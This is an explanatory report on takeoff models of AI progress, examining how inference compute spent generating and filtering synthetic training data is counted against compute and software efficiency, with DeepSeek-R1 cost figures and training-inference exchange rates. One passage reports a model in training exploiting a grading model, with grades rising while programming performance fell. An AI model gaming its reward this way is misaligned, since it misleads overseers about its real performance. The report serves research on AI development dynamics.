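# Inference compute spent on training data in models of AI takeoff

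## What do takeoff models mean by compute, software and data?

A takeoff model is a set of equations that simulates how fast AI capabilities grow once AI contributes to its own development. Economists and AI researchers build these models to find out whether progress would speed up or fade if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" for the fastest case, in which AI-driven progress achieves years of advances in months or less. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) defines one version, a software intelligence explosion, as accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software while the amount of hardware stays constant.

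Definitions like this one divide the causes of progress into physical compute and software, but some of what AI developers do fits neither category well. Suppose a lab spends a million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) having a model write solutions to mathematics problems. Each solution comes with a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. The lab checks the answers, throws away the wrong ones and trains a successor on the rest, and the successor is better. The improvement could be attributed to compute, software progress or data. Published work has precedents for each, and the choice can change what the equations predict.

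### One stock of chips, several uses

Training compute (T) is computation that updates a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference compute runs a trained model to produce output, whether for customers or for the lab's own staff. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas and excludes the final training run. The million GPU-hours in the example are inference compute, since no weights change while the model writes, but their purpose is training. This report calls this overlap generation compute (G), meaning inference compute used to produce, check and filter data on which a lab will train a model.

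Public accounts seldom show G separately. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The estimate does not break down the other nine tenths, which covered scaling experiments, basic research, the generation of synthetic data (data that a model writes) and other work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for data on the share of R&D spending that goes to inference compute and found none.

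According to PPC Land, a trade-news site, the European Commission tells developers in its 2025 guidelines to count synthetic data generation towards a model's training compute, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. Under that rule, the million GPU-hours count as T. Research on takeoff usually classifies them differently because of how it defines software.

### Software efficiency and effective compute

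Software efficiency (S) is the factor by which better algorithms and data multiply the value of a unit of physical compute. Epoch AI explains it with a graph. Put training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical one, and a given way of building models traces a rising line. A better method shifts the line to the left, because the same capability now takes less compute, and the size of the shift is the gain in efficiency. Multiply training compute by that gain and the product is effective compute, the amount the lab would have needed with the old method. (The picture assumes that the shift is equally large at every scale, which may well be false.)

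In a hypothetical example, a lab trains a model for 10 million GPU-hours with the methods of a baseline year, when S = 1. A year later its methods are three times as efficient, so S = 3 and 10 million GPU-hours give an effective compute of 30 million. If the lab also doubles its chips, T is 20 million and effective compute is 60 million.

Suppose that training on the generated solutions for 10 million GPU-hours gives a successor as capable as one that would have taken 15 million on the old data. A modeller who counts only the training run writes T = 10 million and S = 1.5, leaving out the million GPU-hours spent generating the solutions. A modeller who follows the Commission includes them, so T is 11 million and S falls to about 1.36. Effective compute is 15 million either way, but the first method attributes more of it to S and less to T. The first method is closer to common practice. Epoch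 AI points out that when a larger model helps to make a smaller one, people typically count only the smaller model's training, and the compute they leave out then looks like a gain in efficiency.

### The standard law of motion

A takeoff model also needs a rule for how fast S rises. Many models borrow one that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology in a whole economy:

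(dS/dt)/S = θ · S^(−φ) · R^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of software efficiency, which is the change in S per unit of time divided by S. R is research input, the amount of research effort under way at a given moment. In the simplest versions R is labour alone, while in others it also includes experiment compute. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much growth rises with research effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. At λ = 0.4, doubling them raises growth by only about 32%, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent φ (phi) determines how quickly the easy ideas run out, which Ord calls fishing out. At φ = 1, doubling the quality of software halves the growth rate that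 the same research effort yields. The letters vary between papers. Chan and colleagues write A for S, E for R and β for φ, as does Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

Suppose now that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips never grows. Better software then means more research from the same chips, so research input rises in proportion to S. Write this as R = kS, where k is a constant that depends on the hardware. Substituting it into the law gives

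(dS/dt)/S = θ · k^λ · S^(λ−φ)

The only thing on the right-hand side that still moves is S. If λ is larger than φ, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. The dividing line is λ = φ, or λ/φ = 1, and that ratio is r, the returns to software R&D. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, the quantity 1 + λ − φ. It crosses 1 at the same point but otherwise takes different values.)

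People can also try to measure the ratio r. If research input grows at a steady rate g, whoever does the research, the growth rate of S becomes constant only when the slowing effect of S^(−φ) offsets the growth in R^λ. That happens when S grows at λ/φ times g. So r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cunningham and colleagues use this to estimate the returns from two growth rates, one for algorithmic efficiency and one for research effort.

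The step R = kS holds well enough if S measures how efficiently a model runs, because halving the compute a model needs to run lets the same chips hold twice as many automated researchers. But S as defined above measures how efficiently a lab can train a model to a given level, and the existing estimates of r for AI research also use training efficiency. Gains in training efficiency make automated researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues therefore need to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to such gains, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Ord objects that if S is running efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, and that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence.

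### Both sides of the threshold

Take r = 0.7 and r = 1.2, and set λ = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Each doubling of S then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Meanwhile the research workforce has doubled, so each doubling lasts 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. At r = 0.7 a doubling needs 2.69 times the research of its predecessor and takes 35% longer. At r = 1.2 it needs 1.78 times the research and takes 11% less time. If the first doubling takes a month, the next few go like this:

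| Doubling | S afterwards | Days taken at r = 0.7 | Days taken at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2× | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 4× | 41 | 27 |
| Third | 8× | 55 | 24 |
| Fourth | 16× | 74 | 22 |
| Fifth | 32× | 100 | 19 |
| All five | 32× | 300 | 122 |

The r = 0.7 column is Forethought's own example, and the other column applies the same formula. Even at r = 0.7, below the threshold, software improves about thirtyfold in ten months, so a fizzle might not feel slow at the time. The two paths diverge later, with ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold gain) taking about four and a half years at r = 0.7 and a little over six months at r = 1.2.

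If the doublings at r = 1.2 continued forever, they would take about 279 days in total, after which the equation gives an infinite S. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Physical limits must bring r below 1 at some point. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) accounts for this by lowering r at every doubling until r reaches zero at an assumed ceiling, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting point.

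The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, and λ determines how sharply. With λ = 0.4 and r = 1.2, each doubling would take only about 5% less time than the last.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Epoch AI puts most weight on its estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess program with good public records of how many tests its developers ran on proposed changes. That estimate is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has defaults of λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32, so r = 1.25. Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and φ = 1.01. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers working in parallel help each other more than they get in each other's way, the reverse of stepping on toes, so the ratio is probably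 safer to rely on than either exponent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same ratio and concludes that self-accelerating software growth is plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive.

### Software as whatever is left over

Modellers mostly define software as everything except compute, though this algebra doesn't depend on the definition. Forethought's definition covers "basically everything other than raw computer hardware", including techniques for procuring good data. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists synthetic data alongside training algorithms and "any other non-compute improvements". Chan and colleagues also count better synthetic data and training environments as software advances. Epoch AI counts better data as software too, and says this probably makes "algorithmic progress", the common name for growth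 in S, a bit of a misnomer.

When people can estimate how much compute went into a model and how capable it is, but can't observe the lab's methods, it is sensible for them to attribute to software whatever the compute doesn't explain. But generating training data also takes compute, which these people haven't counted, so they attribute its effect to software too.

Data also falls partly under compute and partly under software. Forethought treats more computing power and more data of a similar type as a single source of progress, but counts techniques for getting better data as software. The lab's solutions fit both categories, since they add to the quantity of training data and filtering has raised its quality. Cunningham and colleagues give data its own variable, separate from algorithmic efficiency and from training, experiment and inference compute. In their equations, however, inference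 compute contributes to research and has no direct link to the stock of data.

The law of motion has terms for research input and the current level of software, but no obvious term for a million GPU-hours used to write solutions as training data. Yet these solutions seem to create a feedback loop, in which a better model writes better solutions, the lab trains a better successor on them, and the successor writes even better ones, without anyone having a new idea. Forethought says one limitation of its simulation is that it does not distinguish progress through synthetic data from progress through new algorithms.

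That may do no harm, depending on whether generation compute adds a new loop to the model or is part of an input the model already counts. Past growth in S includes any contribution from generated data, so an r estimated from the past may already include the loop, and a separate term for G would count the same gains twice. Alternatively, the loop may run alongside the one through R, with separate resource requirements and diminishing returns, in which case r alone is the wrong test for acceleration.

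## How is inference compute turned into training data, and what does it cost?

Worked solutions help a model learn to reason, but people can't write nearly enough of them. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao et al., 2025) describes step-by-step traces from human annotators as "prohibitively expensive to collect". AI developers therefore generate traces with models and keep the good ones.

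This works because a model's best attempt at a problem is often better than its typical one. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, with one attempt at each. With 64 attempts at each, it solved 90.0% at least once. Sampling repeatedly and keeping the right answers is a form of amplification, which means getting better output from a model than it gives by default by letting it think longer, try repeatedly or check its work. A lab that can pick out the right attempts can train the next model on better solutions than the current one usually writes.

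### From a problem to a training example

The lab first needs problems, preferably ones whose answers it can check easily. For R1, Guo and colleagues collected about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. They left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to determine whether a proof was correct. The most useful problems are ones the model solves only some of the time, because another solution to a problem it always solves adds little, and attempts at a problem it never solves use compute without producing solutions to train on.

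A model then attempts each problem many times. It writes each trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.

Next the lab checks the attempts. If it knows the correct answer, a short program can compare each attempt with it. If the problem asks for code, the lab can run the code against tests. DeepSeek had no access to the official tests for its competition problems, so it had an earlier model write programs that produced candidate tests. The team dropped any test that rejected solutions known to be correct, then selected tests that caught solutions known to be wrong. When a problem suits neither method, a second model can grade the attempts. DeepSeek gave its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, the reference answer and the attempt, and asked for an analysis and a verdict.

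Models that grade answers widen the range of usable problems, but they make mistakes that a model in training can learn to exploit. When Guo and colleagues trained a model using grades for helpfulness from another model, the grades kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. A program that checks final answers against known correct ones is harder to exploit, although it will accept a right answer reached through bad reasoning.

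The lab discards the failures and usually some of the successes. DeepSeek, for example, removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. The lab may also remove near-copies, because a model learns less from a hundred versions of one argument than from a hundred different arguments. Finally, the lab trains a model to predict the remaining traces token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

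### What DeepSeek generated

DeepSeek built R1 in stages, and more than once used one model's output to train another. It first trained R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes reasoning traces like the successful ones more likely. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. The team sampled several traces for each of a few thousand problems, kept the readable ones with correct answers, and had human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. They then fine-tuned the base model on these examples and ran reinforcement learning again.

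The team used the resulting model to generate the main dataset, sampling several traces for each problem and keeping only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, some of them reused from V3's training data. The average example was 5,355 tokens long, so the full set totaled about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on it in two or three passes and finished R1 with a further 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning.

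Guo and colleagues put the total at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, not counting the base model. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, training R1 took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, or 3% of the total. The 5,000 hours exclude the attempts that the models made during reinforcement learning, and the reinforcement learning runs account for nearly all the other hours.

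DeepSeek also used the dataset for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The team took a model with 32 billion parameters from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, and improved one copy by reinforcement learning and another by fine-tuning it on R1's 800,000 examples. The distilled copy did better on every test they report:

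| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The smaller model therefore improved more from training on a larger model's traces than from searching for good ones itself. The comparison leaves out the compute used to produce R1, so it doesn't show that distillation takes less compute for a lab that has no teacher model yet. But once the teacher and its traces exist, the lab can reuse them. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples.

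### Reconstructing missing reasoning

By 2026 much of this work concerned agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands and reading the results. There are many records of such tasks, but they often contain only the actions, because companies tend to withhold their best models' reasoning and people seldom write theirs down. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoT-Factory*, set out to generate the missing reasoning.

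The obvious method is to show an open model the history of a task, let it reason and choose an action, and keep the reasoning if the action matches the recorded one. This wastes a lot of compute, because many actions are sensible at most points in a task, and the method discards the reasoning for any that differ from the recorded one. It succeeded on 40.7% of first attempts, and 26.3% of the steps still had no acceptable reasoning after eight attempts.

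Zhu and colleagues instead trained a model with 4 billion parameters to take both the history and the recorded action as input and write reasoning that could have led to that action. During sampling, they compared the model's predictions with and without the action and amplified the difference, which kept the reasoning consistent with that action. A 27-billion-parameter model then split each trace into its stated problems and plans and checked each one against the history. With this method, 89.4% of first attempts passed. Processing the whole dataset took 623 GPU-hours, compared with 1,243 for the obvious method, including failures and retries in both cases. Training the model that wrote the reasoning took another 86 GPU-hours.

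When more traces are accepted, training data takes less compute to produce, but it is not necessarily better. At a low randomness setting, 99.5% of steps got an acceptable trace within eight attempts, compared with 99.8% at a high setting. Yet a model trained on the less varied traces from the low setting succeeded 31.3% of the time on a set of 50 tasks, while one trained on the more varied traces succeeded 38.0% of the time. Checking the problems and plans separately also gave an improvement over using the first trace in a valid format, but asking a model to judge each trace as a whole did not.

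### The cost ratio

This report derives its own rough formula for when generating training data takes more compute than training on it. The example numbers are illustrative.

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication or addition. Let N be the number of active parameters, the weights that a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Writing a token takes about 2N FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* uses the same count. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP, of which 2N is for processing the token and roughly 4N is for a backward pass that calculates how each weight should change.

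Suppose the lab wants D tokens of accepted traces. The teacher has Nt active parameters and the student has Ns. A fraction p of what the teacher writes passes the check, so the teacher has to write D/p tokens. The student goes over the accepted traces e times. Then

generation = 2 · Nt · D/p

training = 6 · Ns · e · D

generation / training = Nt / (3 · p · e · Ns)

If the teacher and student are the same size, one in eight traces passes, and the student sees the data once, generating the data takes 8/3 (about 2.7) times as much compute as training on it, or 73% of the combined FLOP.

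Chips also tend to do less arithmetic per hour when they generate than when they train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, which includes a lot of generation, they assume 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoint of the main-text range is a little under half that of the training range, and the midpoint of the appendix range is about a seventh. If generation is a third as efficient as training, the ratio of generation to training is 8 in chip time, and generation takes 89% of the total.

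Other assumptions give very different results:

| Teacher and student | Traces accepted | Passes over the data | Generation / training, in FLOP | Generation's share of FLOP | Share of chip time at a third of the efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 1 in 8 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 89% |
| Same size | 1 in 8 | 3 | 0.9 | 47% | 73% |
| Same size | 9 in 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 27% | 53% |
| Same size | 1 in 100 | 1 | 33 | 97% | 99% |
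| Teacher 10 times larger | 1 in 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 77% | 91% |

The acceptance rate has the widest range and is easy to overestimate. The obvious method in Zhu and colleagues' study accepted 40.7% of first attempts. Eight attempts per step produced an accepted trace for 74% of steps, but would have done so for over 98% if every step had been equally hard. Some steps are much harder than others, and the lab uses all eight attempts on each one that never succeeds. If sampling stops at the first success, these figures imply that at most 23% of all attempts led to an accepted trace. The formula should use this lower rate. Failed traces are also probably longer, since R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. The fraction of tokens kept may therefore be smaller than the fraction of traces kept.

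DeepSeek's figures allow a rough comparison with a real case. Fine-tuning a model with 37 billion active parameters for two or three passes over 4.3 billion tokens takes 1.9 to 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP. At 15 to 35% of the peak speed of DeepSeek's H800 chips, that is 1,500 to 5,400 GPU-hours. Creating the data took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about half to three quarters of the combined chip time. Guo and colleagues don't give the acceptance rate, and they reused some of the data, so the estimate can't confirm the formula in detail.

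Checking the attempts adds compute. If a grading model with Nv active parameters reads every attempt once, the numerator becomes Nt + Nv. In the one-in-eight case, a checker as large as the teacher doubles the ratio to 5.3 and raises generation compute to 84% of the FLOP. Its share of chip time rises less, from 89% to 91%, because a chip can process all the tokens of a finished trace at once, which makes reading more efficient than writing. A checker that writes its own analysis, as DeepSeek-V3 did, takes more compute. Checking can even take more compute than generating the traces. Zhu and colleagues' checker has nearly seven times as many parameters as the model whose traces it checks, so if all of those parameters are active, reading a token takes nearly seven times the FLOP of writing it.

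Software tests use hardly any GPU arithmetic, but they can be slow. Guo and colleagues ran theirs at the same time as generation to avoid leaving the GPUs idle.

### Generation inside reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generation and training alternate within a single run, whereas the methods described so far generate and store a dataset before training on it. R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each question during training. Answers with above-average rewards for their group were made more likely, and those with below-average rewards less likely. Each update used 512 answers to 32 questions. The model generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 updates, and the updated model then generated the next batch. The run's 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million answers in total.

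The run took 198 hours on 512 GPUs, so one cycle of generating, checking and training lasted about 18 minutes on average. After most phases, DeepSeek's software moved the models out of GPU memory to make room for the next phase.

The procedure keeps wrong answers because it learns from them too. Setting p = 1 and e = 1 in the formula gives a generation-to-training ratio of one third, so generation takes a quarter of the FLOP, or half the chip time if it is a third as efficient as training. DeepSeek's method also ran a reference copy of the model over every answer, which raises inference's share of the FLOP to 40%. Answers still contribute almost nothing to the update if all 16 for a question are right or all are wrong, because none is better than average.

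The share of compute that counts as generation depends partly on how reinforcement learning is classified. Guo and colleagues count both of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning runs entirely as training. Under this report's definitions, writing and checking the answers is generation compute (G), and updating the weights is training compute (T). If half the chip time in the two runs went to generation, G would be about 76,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours, or 52% instead of 3%.

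Developers can train several models on one stored dataset, as they did with R1's, but the answers generated in a reinforcement learning run come from the current version of one model and are useful mainly for updating it.

### What companies spend

Denain and Wu provide the closest thing to real budgets. They compare Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI with figures for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

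| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the total from the stock-market documents and made their own estimate of the cost of the final runs. They listed the models each company released, shifting the period by three months because the spending comes before the release. They then converted each model's training FLOP into dollars, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and the chip efficiencies given above. They used a simulation with 50,000 random draws to estimate how uncertainty in these assumptions affects the result.

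These estimates are very uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai's total covers only the computing services it bought from others. The shares are also of spending rather than FLOP, and because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

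For all three companies, the rest of the spending covers much more than data generation, including models that they never released. It also excludes some generation, because Denain and Wu count post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, as part of the final run. Some of the compute used to generate a company's training data may not appear in its accounts. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to train on, and the inference compute behind those answers was not part of MiniMax's R&D compute.

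Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives a more direct figure, saying that "some guesses" put data generation at around 20% of compute. The article doesn't say who made the guesses or how, or whether the 20% refers to R&D compute or to all compute, including that used to serve customers. If 20% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to generating data, the company would have spent about $1 billion on it, twice as much as on its final training runs. The figure is compatible with the much higher shares in the cost-ratio table, because those compare generation only with training on the generated data and leave out pre-training on ordinary text and all experiments.

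### Why FLOP is a poor unit for generation

Generation is often limited by reading from memory rather than by the arithmetic the formula counts. To write each token, a system has to read the model's active weights from memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model running on 20 Nvidia H100 chips. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes about 27, so the chips use roughly 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity.

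The solution is to generate many traces at once, because each reading of the weights can then be used for all of them. In this example, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights at around 500 simultaneous traces, and the cost per trace would fall by a factor of several hundred. This ignores the memory the traces take up, which limits how many can run together. But each trace is generated more slowly. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between cost per token and speed, using limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency.

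Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports benchmarks from November 2026 in which Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system generated about 48,900 tokens per second while handling 1,536 requests at once. The same kind of system generated about 800 tokens per second while handling five. Each user's answer arrived five times faster with five requests, but the system's total output was 61 times lower. The formula assigns 2N FLOP to every token in both cases.

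Data generation should be near the cheap end of this range, because no customer is waiting. Reinforcement learning is less able to accept slow generation in exchange for a lower cost, since slow traces can delay the next update. DeepSeek shortened the wait for its longest traces by having the model predict several tokens ahead and then check those predictions.

Producing R1's main dataset took 5,000 H800 GPU-hours, enough for about 1.8 × 10^22 operations at peak speed. Writing the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek kept needs about 3.2 × 10^20 operations, less than 2% of that. Rejected traces and checking account for some of the difference, and delays in reading from memory probably account for much of the rest.

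The gap between arithmetic and generating capacity also changes over time. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP per second. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales data and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6 times. Generating training data puts similar demands on memory, though it isn't quite the same workload as running agents for customers.

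A takeoff model that measures all compute in FLOP would therefore understate how fast the capacity to generate data has been growing. It would also be inaccurate if it held generation's share of chip time fixed. Suppose a lab starts from the one-in-eight case, with generation a third as efficient as training, and its chips follow the trend Li found. A year later, if training efficiency hasn't changed, generation would take 82% of chip time instead of 89% for the same mix of generation and training.

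## How far can inference compute replace training compute?

Labs also use amplification to give their users better answers. Researchers have measured this use much more than they have measured data generation. They usually estimate how much training compute a lab could save, without losing performance, if its model used more inference compute on each query. This gives an exchange rate between the two kinds of compute, and some takeoff modellers, including GATE's, have adopted such a rate.

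### The exchange rates of 2023

Epoch AI's Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) produced the estimates that Epoch's later work builds on. They fitted curves to results for four techniques before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in late 2024.

For a fixed amount of training compute, a lab gets the best model with about 20 training tokens per parameter, a rule called Chinchilla scaling. Overtraining means exceeding that ratio by training a smaller model on more data. This wastes some training compute, but the smaller model takes less compute to run. Pruning also produces a smaller model, by repeatedly removing the weights closest to zero and retraining the rest. Removing 20% at a time until a tenth of the weights remain takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

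Tree search and repeated sampling both add computation at inference. In tree search, a game-playing program examines possible continuations before it chooses a move, and its operators can change how many it examines without retraining it. Villalobos and Atkinson studied tree search using programs that play the board game Hex. For repeated sampling, they used results from AlphaCode, a system that writes solutions to programming problems. They considered separately the case where every attempt can be checked and the case where only ten can be submitted.

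| Technique | Range in training compute (OOM) | Range in inference compute (OOM) | Inference OOM per training OOM (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Repeated sampling, ten submissions | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The last column divides inference by training to give the exchange rate c, the number of OOM of inference compute that one more OOM of training compute can save.

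These rates are averages, and the actual rate varies along the range. Overtraining saves 0.7 OOM of inference for 1.2 OOM of training, but saving a full OOM of inference takes about 2 OOM of training. With weak Hex programs, 1 OOM of training saved a little over 1.6 OOM of inference, while with strong ones, 1.6 OOM of training saved 1.1 OOM. Near perfect play, training could no longer replace inference, because larger models couldn't reach that level without more search.

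The estimate for tasks with easily checked solutions is the least reliable. Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated their curve over twice the range of the data, and extra samples eventually stopped helping on an easier set of mathematics problems.

In Hex, the range for overtraining and tree search combined was close to the sum of their separate ranges. Villalobos and Atkinson thought most combinations of techniques would do worse. For example, overtraining and pruning both shrink the model, so using one reduces how much the other can save. They expected combinations to save at most 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, unless checking solutions took little compute.

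They concluded that for most language tasks, 1 to 2 OOM more inference compute could save about 1 OOM of training compute. For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning, 2 to 3 OOM could save about 2 OOM. For tasks where checking an answer takes little compute and many attempts can run in parallel, 5 to 6 OOM could save 3 to 4 OOM. They also predicted that companies would use little inference compute in models with many users, and might use more capable, more expensive versions to speed up their own AI research.

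### How a lab should divide its compute

Erdil (2024), in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, used these rates to work out how much compute a lab should use for training and how much for inference. Suppose a lab uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) to train a model and 100 to run it. If c is 1, the lab could use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for inference, and users would get the same performance. Its total compute would fall from 101 zettaFLOP to 20, with 10 for training and 10 for inference.

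The general rule comes from considering a small change. Let T be training compute and I the inference compute that the model uses over its lifetime. Raising T by 1% lowers the I needed for the same performance by about c%. The change costs 0.01 · T and saves 0.01 · c · I, so it is worth making as long as c · I is larger than T. If T is larger, the lab should move compute the other way. Total compute is lowest when

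T = c · I

so training should take a share of c/(1 + c). With c = 2 and 300 zettaFLOP, the lab should spend 200 on training and 100 on inference. The rates in the table give training between 37% and 67% of the total. For the lab to spend ten times as much on one as on the other, c would have to be about 10 or 0.1, and nothing in the table comes near that.

Public data gave some sign of this balance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. A year of generation would therefore use about as much compute as one training run, though Erdil calls the comparison naive because OpenAI ran models of different sizes.

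The rule applies only while a lab can still trade training compute against inference compute. If it has already done everything it can to save inference compute, inference may still use most of its compute. Erdil also leaves out memory limits, the falling price of compute, and the difficulty of predicting demand. The equation has no term for experiments.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that labs should plan training and inference together. The researchers studied 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They gave each model the same inference budget, so smaller models got more attempts at a question, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. On six of eight tasks, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters. On simple reasoning problems, it solved 57.9% with about 27 attempts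 per question. The best model near the Chinchilla ratio had 901 million parameters and the same training compute, and it solved 18.4% with about one attempt per question.

The advantage remained after fine-tuning, but the models are tiny, and the scoring assumes that someone can recognise a right answer among 27. A lab can do this when it generates solutions to problems with known answers, but a customer often can't, so the result may apply better to generating training data than to serving users.

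### Training once and deploying many copies

Erdil's rule keeps performance fixed and minimises compute. Epoch AI later used the same exchange rate to work out what happens to output when compute grows. The argument makes two assumptions. Running twice as many copies of a model doubles its output, and dividing training compute by x while multiplying inference compute by x^c leaves output unchanged. The only formula that satisfies both is

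output ∝ I · T^c

Epoch's example uses c = 1:

| Model | Training compute (10^26 FLOP) | Inference compute (10^26 FLOP) | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

B is A with twice as many copies running. C produces as much as B by using a better-trained model, with no more inference compute than A. D runs twice as many copies of the better-trained model, so it produces four times as much as A with twice the total compute. For other exchange rates, doubling all compute multiplies output by 2^(1 + c), which is between 3 and 8 for the rates in the first table. Output more than doubles because the lab trains the model once and every copy benefits.

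This can't continue indefinitely. Every token takes some minimum amount of compute, and for any task there is probably a level of training beyond which more makes no difference. Epoch also sets aside prices, which would fall as output grew, so the value of the output would rise by less than its quantity. But the exchange only needs to work within some fixed range of ratios of training to inference compute as both grow.

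Epoch extends the argument to an imaginary economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all output becomes more chips. K is the stock of chips, and a fraction q of them does training:

dK/dt ∝ (1 − q) · K · T^c

dT/dt = q · K

Growth accelerates, because each doubling of T multiplies the growth rate of K by 2^c. In this report's own variation, K is fixed, as in a software intelligence explosion. T rises by the same amount every year, and output rises in proportion to T^c. The growth rate of output is c · q · K/T, which falls as T accumulates. Increasing returns to compute therefore aren't enough to accelerate growth on a fixed stock of chips. Something else, such as software efficiency, also has to improve.

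### Do the rates hold for newer models?

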